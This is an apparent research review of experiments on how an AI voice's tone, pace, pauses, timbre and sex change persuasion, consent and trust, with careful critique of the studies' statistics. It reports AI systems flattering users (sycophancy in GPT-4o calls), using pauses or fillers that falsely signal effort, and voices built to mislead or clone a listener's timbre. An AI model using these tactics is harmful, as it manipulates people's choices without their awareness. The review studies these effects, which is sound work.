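Companies that sell voice agents have recordings of far more calls than most academics do, and some publish results. Salient's *I'm Sorry. Now Pay Me* (2025) describes a test of five AI voices on 6,600 payment-collection calls with identical scripts and timing. The best-performing voice was a woman's that sounded about 25 and slightly apologetic. Salient reports that it led to 22 per cent higher payment completion and a 17 per cent lower hang-up rate.

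If Salient's figure of 22 per cent is right, it is the kind of effect that critics of voice AI worry about, in which the same words bring in more money when spoken in a different voice. But Salient doesn't give the payment rate for any of the voices, so readers can't judge how much of the difference could be due to chance. Each of the five voices made 1,320 calls if the company divided them evenly. If all five were equally good and 10 per cent of calls led to a payment, chance alone would typically make the best voice look about 21 per cent better than the worst. With a payment rate of 30 per cent, that gap would be only about 10 per cent.

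To check the claim, an outsider would need the number of calls and payments for each voice. Salient would also have to explain how it assigned voices to borrowers, what it counted as a completed payment, and whether the 22 per cent figure compares the winning voice with the average, the runner-up or the worst. A new round of calls with the winning voice would show whether its result was due to chance.

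Even a successful repeat wouldn't show that the apologetic tone was responsible. The voices differed in sex, apparent age and tone. Two sexes, two ages and three tones make twelve possible combinations, so five voices are too few to separate the effects. Salient could isolate the effect of tone fairly easily by testing apologetic, neutral and assertive versions of one voice. If the apologetic version did best, it would still be unclear whether it is fair to collect money by sounding sorry when the software presumably feels no regret.

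### Telephone fraud

Scam calls can have higher stakes than any of these, but there is less evidence about the caller's voice. *Vishing* (Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on voice-call fraud, which is usually called "vishing". It cites US losses to telephone fraud of $850 million in 2023, with a median loss of $1,480. Common scams include calls from a fake IT department, a fake police officer or a supposed relative who urgently needs money, sometimes in an AI copy of the relative's voice.

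In their review, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues say the telephone appeals to scammers mainly because of timing. A scammer can adapt to each answer, and the victim can't put the message aside to think, as they could with an email. The researchers also use the elaboration likelihood model to explain why a distracted victim might miss inconsistencies in the scammer's story. This is plausible, but the model comes from general research on persuasion, and they found very few speech-technology studies of vishing itself.

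Researchers have proposed several vocal signs of a scam in progress. The effort of deceiving and persuading may affect the scammer's voice, a victim who is falling for the scam may sound more engaged, and the two may start to speak more alike. Some of these signs resemble what happened in the survey calls, where people who were about to agree produced more backchannels. But a pleasant conversation with a real bank employee could sound the same, so a warning system that relied on such signs might raise many false alarms.

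Data on lying are easier to find than data on scams, but they often come from staged situations. In one study, students stole a token and then denied it under questioning. People who lie because a researcher asked them to may not sound like professional criminals. A scammer who makes the same call fifty times a day may not sound nervous at all, and an AI caller would have no nervousness to hide.

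Scams also usually depend on a lie, such as the caller claiming to be a police officer, that anyone who knew the facts could spot in a transcript. An urgent voice might make the lie more effective, but the story is urgent too. To find out how much the voice adds, researchers would have to tell the same lie in different voices, presumably in simulated scams.

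## Experiments that vary a machine's voice or timing

With synthetic speech, researchers can present the same sentence in many voices without using actors, who may get louder when they try to talk faster. They can also present the same lie in several voices, the test that research on telephone fraud still needs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, came close to running that test in Mandarin.

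The researchers used a commercial speech synthesiser to make a neutral female voice and five others, meant to sound authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain. Each of the five had a normal and an exaggerated version. In the main study, 36 people used a mock website where a voice either helped them shop or gave them false information about politics, climate and health. In some tasks they chose between options, one of which the researchers wanted them to pick. In others they rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to buy something or how much they trusted what they had heard.

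### From 2.9 to 61.7 per cent

Zhang and colleagues report that the voice changed behaviour by up to 2,027.6 per cent, which is the relative increase from the neutral to the exaggerated voice in the shopping task. Participants chose the target product 2.9 per cent of the time when the voice was neutral, 35.3 per cent when it was authoritative and 61.7 per cent when the authority was exaggerated.

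The rise from 2.9 to 61.7 per cent is 58.8 percentage points, or a relative increase of 2,027.6 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the relative increase depends heavily on how small the starting figure is, as a comparison with the information task shows.

| Task | Neutral voice | Authoritative voice | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | 2.9% | 61.7% (exaggerated) | 58.8 | 2,027.6% |
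| Choosing information | 22.7% | 77.3% (normal) | 54.6 | 240.5% |

The voice moved about the same share of choices in both tasks, yet one relative rise is more than eight times the other.

The neutral-voice figure for shopping may also rest on a single choice, because the three shopping percentages are consistent with 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If one more person had picked the target with the neutral voice, the relative rise would have dropped to 950 per cent, while the rise in percentage points would have dropped only from 58.8 to 55.9.

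The 2.9 per cent in the neutral condition is oddly low. A diagram of the design shows the target beside two alternatives, so someone choosing at random would pick it about a third of the time. Something other than the voice, perhaps the particular products, probably made the target unpopular. The normal authoritative voice only raised the figure to 35.3 per cent, which is about the level of chance.

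Results for the neutral voice also varied in the information task. Participants hearing it chose the target 22.7 per cent of the time when it was the control for the authoritative voice, 27.2 per cent for the emotional voice and 34.8 per cent for the friendly voice. The neutral voice was meant to be the same each time, so this 12-point spread must come from the material, the order of the tasks or chance.

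Each participant also made many choices and heard neutral, normal and exaggerated voices in turn. This provides more data from each person, but it can also help participants work out what the study is about. One said that by the second change of voice they were sure there were several voices. Someone who notices that one option sounds different may pick it because it stands out, or because they think the researchers want them to react to it.

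The researchers recruited participants by snowball sampling, in which people pass the invitation on to others they know. The participants were 22.6 years old on average and weren't spending their own money.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the texts slightly to suit each voice, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of delivery from the effect of wording.

In Van Zant and Berger's choice experiment, 1,313 listeners heard identical words, and a persuasive reading changed the choices of about five in 100. An effect more than ten times as large, found in 36 people, needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, ideally with fixed wording and one choice per person.

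### Voices that backfired

The ratings moved much less than the choices, and some moved the wrong way for a manipulator.

| Voice | Intention to buy (1–7), neutral and changed voice | Trust in false information (1–7), neutral and changed voice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 3.12 to 3.76 | 4.97 to 5.20 |
| Friendly | 2.88 to 3.23 | 4.91 to 4.42 |
| Urgent | 3.50 to 3.74 | 4.78 to 3.85 |

The urgent and friendly voices, which were supposed to mislead people, both made them trust false information less. The urgent voice lowered trust by almost a full point. Some participants said the friendly voice sounded too casual or too much like a sales pitch.

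The gains in shopping were less certain. The strength of the voice had no reliable overall effect on intention to buy, although its effect differed between voices. When the researchers exaggerated the urgency, intention fell to 3.24, below the neutral figure. The neutral ratings in the table also range from 2.88 to 3.50, a spread about as large as the biggest gain.

Zhang and colleagues designed the urgent voice to be fast and loud, but they measured fewer syllables or stressed sounds per second in both versions of it than in the neutral voice, and the exaggerated version was 6.5 decibels quieter. The exaggerated recordings were shorter in total, so the automatic count may have missed some syllables. Still, it would be risky to conclude from this experiment that fast speech makes people suspicious.

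As planned, the authoritative voice was lower and slower than the neutral voice, by about two semitones and 15 per cent in its exaggerated version. But it also sounded rougher, judging by its lower ratio of tone to noise, so pitch and pace may not explain its effect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these manipulations often worked without people consciously detecting them, which is only partly right. When asked at the end, participants identified the type of voice correctly 76 per cent of the time. In an earlier test, 24 other listeners tried to tell normal from exaggerated versions and were correct only 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Most listeners could apparently hear that a voice was authoritative or emotional, but they may not have realised that it was affecting their choices. That kind of unawareness is closer to what the hidden-influence account of manipulation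 requires.

In interviews about choosing products, many participants said they liked lively, warm voices, and some said they disliked serious ones, yet the authoritative voice had the largest effect on their choices. People may be poor judges of what persuades them, or the odd baseline may explain the result more than the voice does.

### One word, 20 per cent faster

Some voice assistants now ask aloud for permission to use personal data, a request they previously sent to a phone app. *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which tested whether a company could get more people to agree by making a much smaller change, speaking one of the options faster.

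In one experiment, a synthetic voice described what data an imaginary fitness app wanted, then said "Please choose Decline or Accept." Researchers sped up "Decline" by 20 per cent for some listeners and "Accept" for others, while a control group heard both words at normal speed. The researchers expected people to favour whichever word was slower, because it would stand out more.

The requests also varied in how intrusive they were. The mildest was for a person's fitness goals and gender, which would be shared with nobody and deleted after the conversation. The most intrusive was for their medical history, which would be shared with companies worldwide and kept for ten years. Each of the 594 participants in the final sample, all from the UK, heard one request and clicked a button to accept or decline.

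| Request | Both words at normal speed | Faster "Decline" | Faster "Accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 87.3% accepted | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Medium | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| Intrusive | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

Speed made no statistically significant difference at any level of intrusiveness (p = 0.380, 0.193 and 0.594). It also didn't affect how satisfied people were with their choice, or how much they thought the speed of the two words had influenced them.

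Leschanowsky and colleagues then noticed that acceptance tended to be higher in both groups that heard a faster word. When they merged the two groups and compared them with the control group, the difference was significant (p = 0.047). They rightly advise caution. They chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the result contradicts their theory, since rushing "Accept" should have made people less likely to accept. A new experiment that specified the merged comparison in advance would test whether the effect is real.

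The null result is also limited by sample size. Each medium-intrusiveness group had about 64 people, so the experiment was likely to detect a difference between two of these groups only if it was around 24 percentage points or more. It could easily have missed an effect of five points, which would be commercially useful.

The change in speed was also slight. If "Decline" normally takes half a second, speaking it 20 per cent faster saves less than a tenth of a second. Listeners could see both options as buttons, so they didn't need to catch either word. The experiment therefore can't show whether a voice agent would gain by rushing through the part about medical records and ten years of storage, which people would have to hear and understand before they could object.

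Acceptance depended far more on what the app asked for than on how fast the voice said one word. In the control group, acceptance was 62 percentage points lower for the intrusive request than for the mild one, so people were evidently listening to the words.

An earlier study by the same team, with 343 people, compared spoken and written requests. People said they were less likely to accept the medium request when it was spoken. For the mild and intrusive requests, the difference wasn't reliable after the researchers corrected for three comparisons. Some participants wanted a written version or a link, and one said that an AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all". A company that switches from text to speech might therefore get less consent.

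Leschanowsky and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva on voice fidelity, meaning how closely a synthetic voice resembles natural speech. Fidelity affected which options people chose, often without their noticing. But the experiment mainly concerned situations with more than one agent. If a natural voice presents one option and a robotic voice the other, listeners can compare them. Fidelity may matter less on an ordinary call, where they hear only one voice.

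### A cheerful voice and a flat one

In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether pleasant voices sell more products than dull ones. They asked 335 people to imagine shopping with a voice assistant. Each person heard one type of voice read reviews of six household products, and rated how likely they were to buy each product and how compelling and convincing the voice was.

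Pias and colleagues report that positive and neutral tones were more persuasive than negative ones. But they used a happy or excited tone only for favourable reviews and a sad or frustrated tone only for unfavourable ones, so comparing the happy voice with the sad one also means comparing good reviews with bad ones.

The neutral voice read both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so it is the fair comparison for the other voices. For favourable reviews, the positive and neutral voices were about equally persuasive. For unfavourable reviews, the neutral voice was more persuasive than the negative one and did more to put people off buying. The experiment therefore gives little reason to make a sales agent sound cheerful, but some reason to avoid making it sound gloomy.

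Participants' comments suggest why cheerfulness might not help. Some found an upbeat voice sincere and friendly, while others suspected that it was trying to sell them something. Several liked the flat voice because it seemed calm and unbiased. If listeners react in opposite ways, a company might gain by matching the tone to the caller even when the average effect is close to zero.

The voice's apparent age and sex also mattered, but only in combination. Listeners found a middle-aged woman's voice about 0.4 standard deviations less persuasive than either a middle-aged man's or a younger woman's. The researchers made the synthetic voices sound older by lowering their pitch and changing their pace.

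Nobody bought anything, so neither result shows that a voice changed a purchase. The voice's age and sex had no significant direct effect even on the stated likelihood of buying. Pias and colleagues found an indirect effect, in which the voice changed how persuasive it seemed, and people who found it more persuasive were more willing to follow the review. As in Van Zant and Berger's choice experiment, the researchers only measured listeners' impressions of the voice, so willingness to follow the review could have made the voice seem more persuasive.

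Participants in these experiments knew they were judging a voice assistant, but its tone still affected how convincing they found it. This suggests that people don't simply disregard an artificial voice's tone as a product setting.

The tone that increases trust seems to depend on the situation. Pias and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which an urgent tone increased trust in a voice agent during emergencies. In another experiment, by Torre and colleagues, people in an investment game trusted a voice agent more when they could hear a smile in its recommendation.

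### Voices that resemble the listener's

The marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun has studied whether people find a voice more persuasive when its timbre resembles their own. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. A human salesperson can copy a customer's pace but can do little to match their timbre, whereas voice-cloning software can imitate it.

The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026) reports that Hyun's team first compared the voices of entrepreneurs on the television show *Shark Tank* with those of the investors they were pitching to, and found that similar voices were more persuasive. The university counts more than 7,000 pitches over 14 seasons. This is probably the number of entrepreneur-investor pairs, since the show has had far fewer pitches. If so, each pitch appears several times in the data, and the sample is less informative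 than its size suggests.

The team also studied Kickstarter, a website where people raise money from the public for projects. They had no recordings of the contributors, so they measured how close each speaker's voice was to an average voice. In her doctoral thesis, *A Threat or a Promise?* (2023), Hyun reports that across 2,791 campaigns, those whose speakers had more average voices raised more money and succeeded more often.

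These were real decisions about money, but the evidence is correlational. Hyun measured timbre with a method that speech software uses to represent sounds, and a microphone or a noisy room can alter the measurements. People with more experience or money may also make better recordings and run better campaigns. An average voice is also different from a voice like the listener's.

The laboratory studies are more relevant to voice AI. In five of them, Hyun found that people trusted a recommender more when its voice resembled theirs, and were then more likely to accept the recommendation. Some recommenders were human and others were AI simulations. The version published in 2026 includes four experiments with advertisements. Hyun told Nautilus, in *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), that the effect of timbre remained after the team accounted for gender and pitch.

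The effect seems to depend on how much else people know. On Kickstarter it was weaker when the site's staff had endorsed a campaign, and Hyun says similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to evaluate what they hear. Both would fit the idea that people use the voice as a shortcut. A customer who can check reviews or compare prices should be harder to influence this way than one alone on the phone with a company they don't know.

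A voice agent could in principle use vocal similarity more systematically than any person, because software can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, and callers provide that much when they explain why they called. But none of the AI voices in Hyun's experiments sounded exactly like the participant. Hyun suspects that people might find a very close copy creepy, particularly if they learned that a company had made it on purpose.

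Similarity in personality may make people more careful. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* reports that people enjoyed a voice assistant more when they identified with its personality, but were also more critical. Personality involves wording as well as voice, so this doesn't contradict Hyun's result, but it is a reason to doubt that familiarity always makes listeners less careful.

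### Liking a voice and doing what it says

Much of the research on voice assistants measures only people's impressions. Penn State Smeal's *Hey Siri* describes three studies of how fast Alexa should talk, in which people preferred a moderate speed. They were more likely to see Alexa as a partner at moderate and fast speeds than at a slow one, though most saw it as a robot at every speed. *Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* describes an experiment that varied an assistant's intonation and speech rate, but the 580 participants only reported how they perceived the assistant.

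The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that humanlike qualities in a voice made an assistant more enjoyable, and that this enjoyment reduced both the security risk people perceived and their intention to stop using the assistant.

The headline overstates the finding, since people who see less risk aren't necessarily disregarding a risk they have seen, and those who intend to keep an assistant might still not tell it a bank password. Still, if the result holds, a warm voice could affect how cautious people are even if the assistant never argues that the product is safe. A direct test would vary how humanlike the same assistant's voice sounds and count how many people share sensitive information with it.

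People's ratings of an AI agent may not predict whether they follow it. In a study described by Georgia Tech, psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni had people answer trivia questions, see an AI agent's answer and decide whether to change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less they changed their answers. Scott-Sharoni had expected people to follow agents they liked, but concluded that people's higher ratings of humanlike agents "didn't line up with their behavior".

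This correlation between ratings and behaviour can't show that making an agent more humanlike reduces its influence. Perhaps people see a humanlike agent as about as fallible as a person, and expect a more mechanical one to get trivia right. A company that chose its agent's voice by asking customers which one they liked best might not get the one that sells most. A regulator who used such ratings to look for manipulation could likewise miss the most influential voices.

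### Pauses in a text chat

Researchers have also varied when a machine replies. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a text-only chatbot that paused as a good listener might.

They began with speech, however, analysing ten videos of counselling sessions and identifying 289 moments at which the counsellor's timing seemed to serve a purpose. The counsellor answered a practical question at once in 29 per cent of these, and waited two or three seconds before asking for clarification in 27 per cent. Long silences of up to 16 seconds, which let someone in distress recover, made up only 2 per cent.

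The chatbot classified each message and chose how long to pause before replying based on the category. If a user wrote that people like them never succeed, it might wait two or three seconds before asking how an experience had made them feel. If the user asked what to do, it answered without a deliberate delay.

Fifty people each had two conversations, one about problems at work and one about a romantic relationship. Half of them used the pausing chatbot, and half used one that always replied as soon as it could. Those who used the pausing chatbot found it more humanlike, smoother and more interactive, and they disclosed more and engaged more. In the conversations about work, they also rated it higher for listening and for affective trust, which is trust based on feeling that someone cares rather than on their competence.

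The pausing chatbot also had different instructions about what to write, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of silence on trust. It asked people to expand on their stories, helped them see a problem from another angle and sometimes led them through a breathing exercise. A question such as "How did that experience make you feel?" would probably draw out more disclosure with or without the pauses.

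The two chatbots also had different status lines. The ordinary one displayed "Thinking..." or "Answering..." while it was working, and the other could display "Assistant is reflecting quietly" during a pause. Users may have responded to that description more than to the delay. To isolate timing, the researchers would need two chatbots with the same replies and status line, with pauses added to only one.

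That status line is also a mild version of a problem that voice agents could have. The designers chose it so that a pause would look like attention rather than a slow system, but the length of the pause came from a list of strategies, and the software didn't need the time to reflect. A user who felt that the assistant was taking their problem seriously would have misunderstood why it was quiet, even though the aim was to support them.

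The disclosure result is about behaviour, since it is based on what people typed. But participants read a story about a young adult with career or relationship problems and then talked to the chatbot as that person. People may reveal an invented character's secrets more freely than their own.

### Why nine seconds means something else on the phone

The response delay that works best in a text chat can't be applied directly to a voice agent. People are used to waiting while someone types, and during a nine-second wait they can reread their question, watch a progress indicator, or check another window. After nine seconds of silence on the phone, most callers would wonder if the line had gone dead.

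People expect much quicker replies in spoken conversation, where nine seconds is about 45 times the usual gap between turns. When Amazon's Alexa asks aloud for permission to use someone's data, it waits eight seconds for an answer before sending the person to the phone app, according to Leschanowsky and colleagues.

A wait that makes an answer look carefully considered in a chat could therefore have the opposite effect on a call. It might make the agent seem broken, or lead the caller to fill the silence by explaining, repeating or giving in. To appear thoughtful, a voice agent would probably have to use a much shorter pause or say something first.

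Slow answers can nevertheless increase reliance on a machine. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and colleagues in which people trusted an algorithm more, and followed its advice more often, when it responded slowly and its advice was accurate. People may assume that a slow answer took more effort, as they do with human advisers. Or the wait may give them time to think about the problem themselves, which helps them recognise good advice.

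If people infer effort from a delay, a company can make bad advice more convincing by adding one, and the inference will be false whenever the computer had the answer ready. A delay should help people reject bad advice if they use the time to think. Park and colleagues found the benefit with accurate advice, which fits the second explanation a little better but doesn't rule out the first.

Jiang and colleagues' review reports that a conversational agent's replies can seem mechanical and shallow if they come too quickly, and can confuse or irritate people if they are consistently slow. The right speed depends on the purpose of the conversation, since people want quick answers to practical questions and more patience when they are upset. A voice agent helping someone cancel a booking because of a bereavement might need to change its timing during the call.

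### "Mhm", "um" and talking over people

A machine can also use backchannels, brief responses such as "hmm" and "yeah", to show that it is listening. According to Jiang and colleagues, these made people feel more heard in earlier experiments with voice agents. Pias and colleagues cite work by Papenmeier and Topp in which meaningful acknowledgements from a conversational agent made it seem more competent.

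Feeling heard doesn't necessarily lead to agreement. Someone who feels that an agent has understood their objection may trust it more, or may feel confident enough to hold firm. Backchannels could also affect a decision indirectly by keeping people talking. A caller who hears an encouraging "mhm" after mentioning money troubles may say more about them, and a company could use those details in its next offer. People disclosed more to Jiang and colleagues' chatbot, which makes this plausible, but that chatbot produced no sound.

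The survey calls described earlier are only indirect evidence, because the person being invited made the backchannels. An agent that makes them itself may not get the same result.

Jiang and colleagues report that developers have used humanlike fillers to cover the time software needs to prepare an answer, and that these fillers make a system seem more interactive. A short "um, let me check" during a database search accurately signals to the caller that the agent is still there and working, but the same words are misleading if the answer was ready all along.

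A fairly simple experiment could separate these uses. One group of callers would hear a filler during a real delay, a second would hear one the software had added to an instant reply, and a third would hear no filler. If the first two groups both followed the advice more often than the third, people would be responding to the appearance of effort rather than to anything the filler revealed about the system.

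None of the experiments described here tested a machine that interrupts people on purpose. Studies of human conversation suggest that interrupting makes speakers less likeable, but callers might judge a machine more leniently if they assume it has misheard them. They might also give up sooner because they see little point in being offended by software.

### What the experiments measured

In most of these experiments, people gave ratings or made choices that cost them no money. People spent real money in the Kickstarter campaigns, but the researchers didn't choose the voices.

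| Source | Feature varied | Medium | Sample | Behaviour or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Style of voice, with small changes in wording | Synthetic speech on a mock website | 36 people | Simulated choices and ratings |
| Leschanowsky and colleagues, main study | Speed of one word | Synthetic speech | 594 people | Accepting or declining an imaginary app's request |
| Leschanowsky and colleagues, earlier study | Speech or writing | Synthetic speech and text | 343 people | Ratings, including stated likelihood of accepting |
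| Pias and colleagues | Tone, apparent age and sex | Synthetic speech | 335 people | Ratings, including stated likelihood of buying |
| Hyun, Kickstarter analysis | Natural closeness to an average voice | Recorded human speech | 2,791 campaigns | Real funding, correlation only |
| *Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* | Intonation and speech rate | Voice assistant | 580 people | Ratings |
| Jiang and colleagues | Pauses, instructions and status messages | Text chat | 50 people | Ratings and what people typed in a role-play |

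## Trials of whole spoken conversations with AI

A phone call with an AI differs from a page of its arguments because the AI can answer objections, the person listens and speaks instead of reading, and the voice has a particular tone, pace and timing. If the call changes more minds, any of these differences could be the reason, but only tone, pace and timing count as delivery.

### From reading to typing back

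Text studies involve no voice, so they can measure the effect of answering objections on its own. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had some UK adults read a political message written by an AI and others hold a typed conversation with it, which lasted nine minutes on average. With GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the conversation moved attitudes 2.94 percentage points further than the message did. This was an increase of 41 per cent, which implies a shift of about 7 points from reading and 10 from chatting. With the later GPT-4.5, the increase was 52 per cent. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

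Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found no such advantage among 200 people in Israel. Participants answered five yes-or-no questions about policy, then either discussed them on Telegram or read a paragraph about each. Those who chatted with an AI changed 19.2 per cent of their answers, compared with 18.4 per cent for those who read paragraphs it had written.

But each group had only 50 people, and the uncertainty range for both figures runs from about 1 per cent to more than 36. The experiment also had no group that simply answered the questions twice, so some of the changes may not have been due to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' research had nearly 77,000 participants, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), so its result deserves more weight.

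An AI phone call could therefore be much more persuasive than a leaflet even if its voice added nothing. To measure what the voice adds, researchers need to compare the call with a typed chat.

### Ten minutes on feminism

The most detailed trial of spoken persuasion by AI doesn't make that comparison. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after.

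The researchers told the model to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or to discuss the subject with no assigned stance. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead of talking to the AI. The conversations averaged a little over ten minutes.

| Model's stance | Shift compared with the control group | Conversations in which the model introduced evidence | Conversations in which it engaged with the person's reasons |
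|---|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| None assigned | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
| "Too far" | 0.38 points towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

All three shifts were statistically significant. The model changed people's views even without an assigned stance, and it was more persuasive when its instructions matched the way it already leaned. When it had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it hedged more and changed the subject more often. It engaged with the reasons of 92 per cent of the people who agreed with it, but only 25 per cent of those who disagreed.

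These differences suggest that better arguments changed more minds. But the model used evidence more often when arguing that feminism has gone too far than when it had no stance, and opinions shifted by almost the same amount in both cases. Good arguments for the "too far" position may also be scarcer, or people may be less willing to admit that one convinced them.

The trial shows that a spoken AI can change opinions, but not whether speech made it more persuasive, because no participants typed to the same model and Frantzi and colleagues didn't vary the voice. The researchers call the set-up full-duplex because participants could interrupt the AI. GPT-4o wrote the replies and a separate synthesiser read them out, whereas in GPT-Live the same model chooses the words and produces the voice.

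The researchers measured opinions only once after the conversation, so the shifts might have faded by the next day. About 29 per cent of the people who passed the first attention check are missing from the final sample, many because of technical trouble. There was weak evidence that the losses differed between groups (p = 0.064), which could have biased the comparison slightly.

### Flattery changed the experience

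Frantzi and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, which they defined as reinforcing someone's opinion while avoiding any real challenge to it. They used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify each conversation transcript as sycophantic or not. It labelled 98 per cent of conversations with no assigned stance as sycophantic, and 87 per cent of the others.

People in the sycophantic conversations felt that the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found the model more persuasive, but their opinions didn't shift any further than other people's (b = −0.05, p = 0.839). Ratings of persuasiveness were also a poor guide to opinion change across the assigned stances, where people found the model about equally persuasive whether it moved them by one point or by less than half a point.

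These results don't rule out that flattery persuades. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to a flattering or a blunt model, and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked flattery. With a standard error of 0.25, the data are compatible with flattery moving opinions by about half a point in either direction, which is more than the whole effect of the "too far" conversations.

The finding also does not apply to a flattering tone of voice. Gemini read transcripts, so it could judge praise in words but not the warmth of an "I see" or an admiring pause.

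### 4,300 phone calls

A much larger trial did vary the voice, but only whether it sounded male or female. Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University wanted to know why some studies find women less politically persuasive than men. Listeners might give a woman's voice less authority, or men and women might argue differently. Even trained actors find it hard to change only their apparent sex in a live conversation, but a synthesiser can give the same AI a male or a female voice.

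*Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, published in PNAS. About 4,300 US adults took calls about government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. Before the call, they answered three questions on each subject, which the researchers combined into one attitude score. *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper report, adds that the calls lasted two or three minutes and that GPT-4o argued against the person's position, using one of 14 synthetic voices. Participants knew in advance that they would talk to an AI.

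On average, the calls moved attitudes towards the AI's side, and male and female voices were about equally persuasive. People changed their minds more about defence than about aid to the poor, and women changed their minds more than men did.

This is a strong null result for the sex of the voice. If half of the participants heard a male voice and half a female one, a simple comparison would probably detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. Van Zant and Berger's speakers changed attitudes by 0.21 on average when they tried to persuade with their voices alone, so the trial was large enough to find an effect half that size.

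The average may still hide differences between topics. The team's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and no such penalty for male ones. Век describes the penalty as small and based on an exploratory analysis, so a new trial would need to confirm it. If it is real, a company could gain by matching the voice's sex to the topic, even though neither sex does better overall.

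### What the null result means for pace, pauses and tone

The trial provides almost no evidence about pace, pauses or emotional tone, because the researchers compared male with female voices, not fast with slow speech or warm with flat tones. If a warm tone had made every voice twice as persuasive, male and female voices would still have been equally persuasive, and the comparison would not have revealed the effect of tone.

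Male voices are usually much lower than female ones, so they should have an advantage if lower voices are simply more persuasive. Dolan mentions experiments from 2015 in which voters tended to prefer candidates with lower voices, but preferring a candidate isn't the same as accepting an argument about defence spending. Listeners may also judge a voice against others of the same sex, so a low female voice could still sound more confident than a high one.

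The words weren't identical across calls either. Every voice had the same prompt, but GPT-4o composed its replies during the call. If people spoke more curtly to female voices, for instance, the AI may have answered them differently. The result is therefore the total effect of changing the voice, including any effect on what the person and the AI said.

The researchers could use the recordings to check whether some voices did better than others of the same sex, and whether those voices were faster, louder or more varied in pitch. But 14 voices are too few to separate the effects of many features. With 4,300 people, each voice made about 300 calls if the team divided them evenly, so a comparison between two voices would be reliable only if they differed by roughly 0.23 standard deviations.

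### Speaking against typing

A few trials have randomly assigned people to speak or type to an AI. The largest covered here, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), tested whether an AI could persuade people in the US to choose products with less wasteful packaging. Some of the 576 participants spoke with one of four animated characters: a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. Others typed to a chatbot or had no conversation. Everyone chose between pairs of products on a screen before and after this stage.

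All four talking characters increased sustainable choices more than the chatbot did, by an estimated 0.398 to 0.604 in the study's regression. Their estimated advantage over no conversation at all was almost the same (0.401 to 0.609), so the typed conversation seems to have had hardly any effect on what people chose.

The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both had an ordinary persona and the same facts about packaging. The woman still did better, but she had a face as well as a voice, and Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn credit the combination instead of the voice alone. Different software ran the spoken and typed conversations, so the wording may have differed too. People can also say and hear more in five minutes than they can type and read, which could have let the talking characters say more to make their case.

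In *Future You* (2025), a smaller trial, people conversed with an AI simulation of their future self through text, voice or a talking avatar. The paper reports no significant difference between the three in trust, engagement or persuasion. Its statistics imply 92 participants in four groups, including a control group. With about 23 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more.

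Marketing researchers have also had mixed results. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, by Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, suggests that the quality of synthetic speech may matter a great deal. They found that prosody aligned with information structure (roughly, stressing the words that carry new or important information) made an agent seem more human and improved attitudes to the brand. Stress on particular words might also help explain why Van Zant and Berger's persuasive readings worked. If speech quality does matter that much, trials with older, flatter voices could underestimate how persuasive current ones are. But speech can also put people off, as Leschanowsky and colleagues found with one of their requests for personal data.

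Even if voice were clearly more persuasive than text, that wouldn't show that delivery was responsible. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) proposes that voice and text assistants might differ in how human they seem and how much mental effort they demand. A listener can't skim or look back, so speech could be harder to evaluate than text however the voice delivers it. To separate this from the effect of tone, a trial needs a typed version and at least two spoken versions that differ in tone.

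### An audio group of 24

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, ran a small spoken experiment within a study of mostly typed debates. They asked people how much they agreed with a claim, such as that social media makes people stupid, and had GPT-5 argue the other side. After each of the AI's messages, people rated their agreement again from 0 to 100.

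In the audio group, 24 people could speak to the AI and hear its replies. They moved further towards the AI's position than a control group whose conversations were about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats (p = 0.002). Going by the reported totals, that control group had only nine people. The typed debates also moved people further than the control did, but Moore and colleagues don't report a direct test of audio against text.

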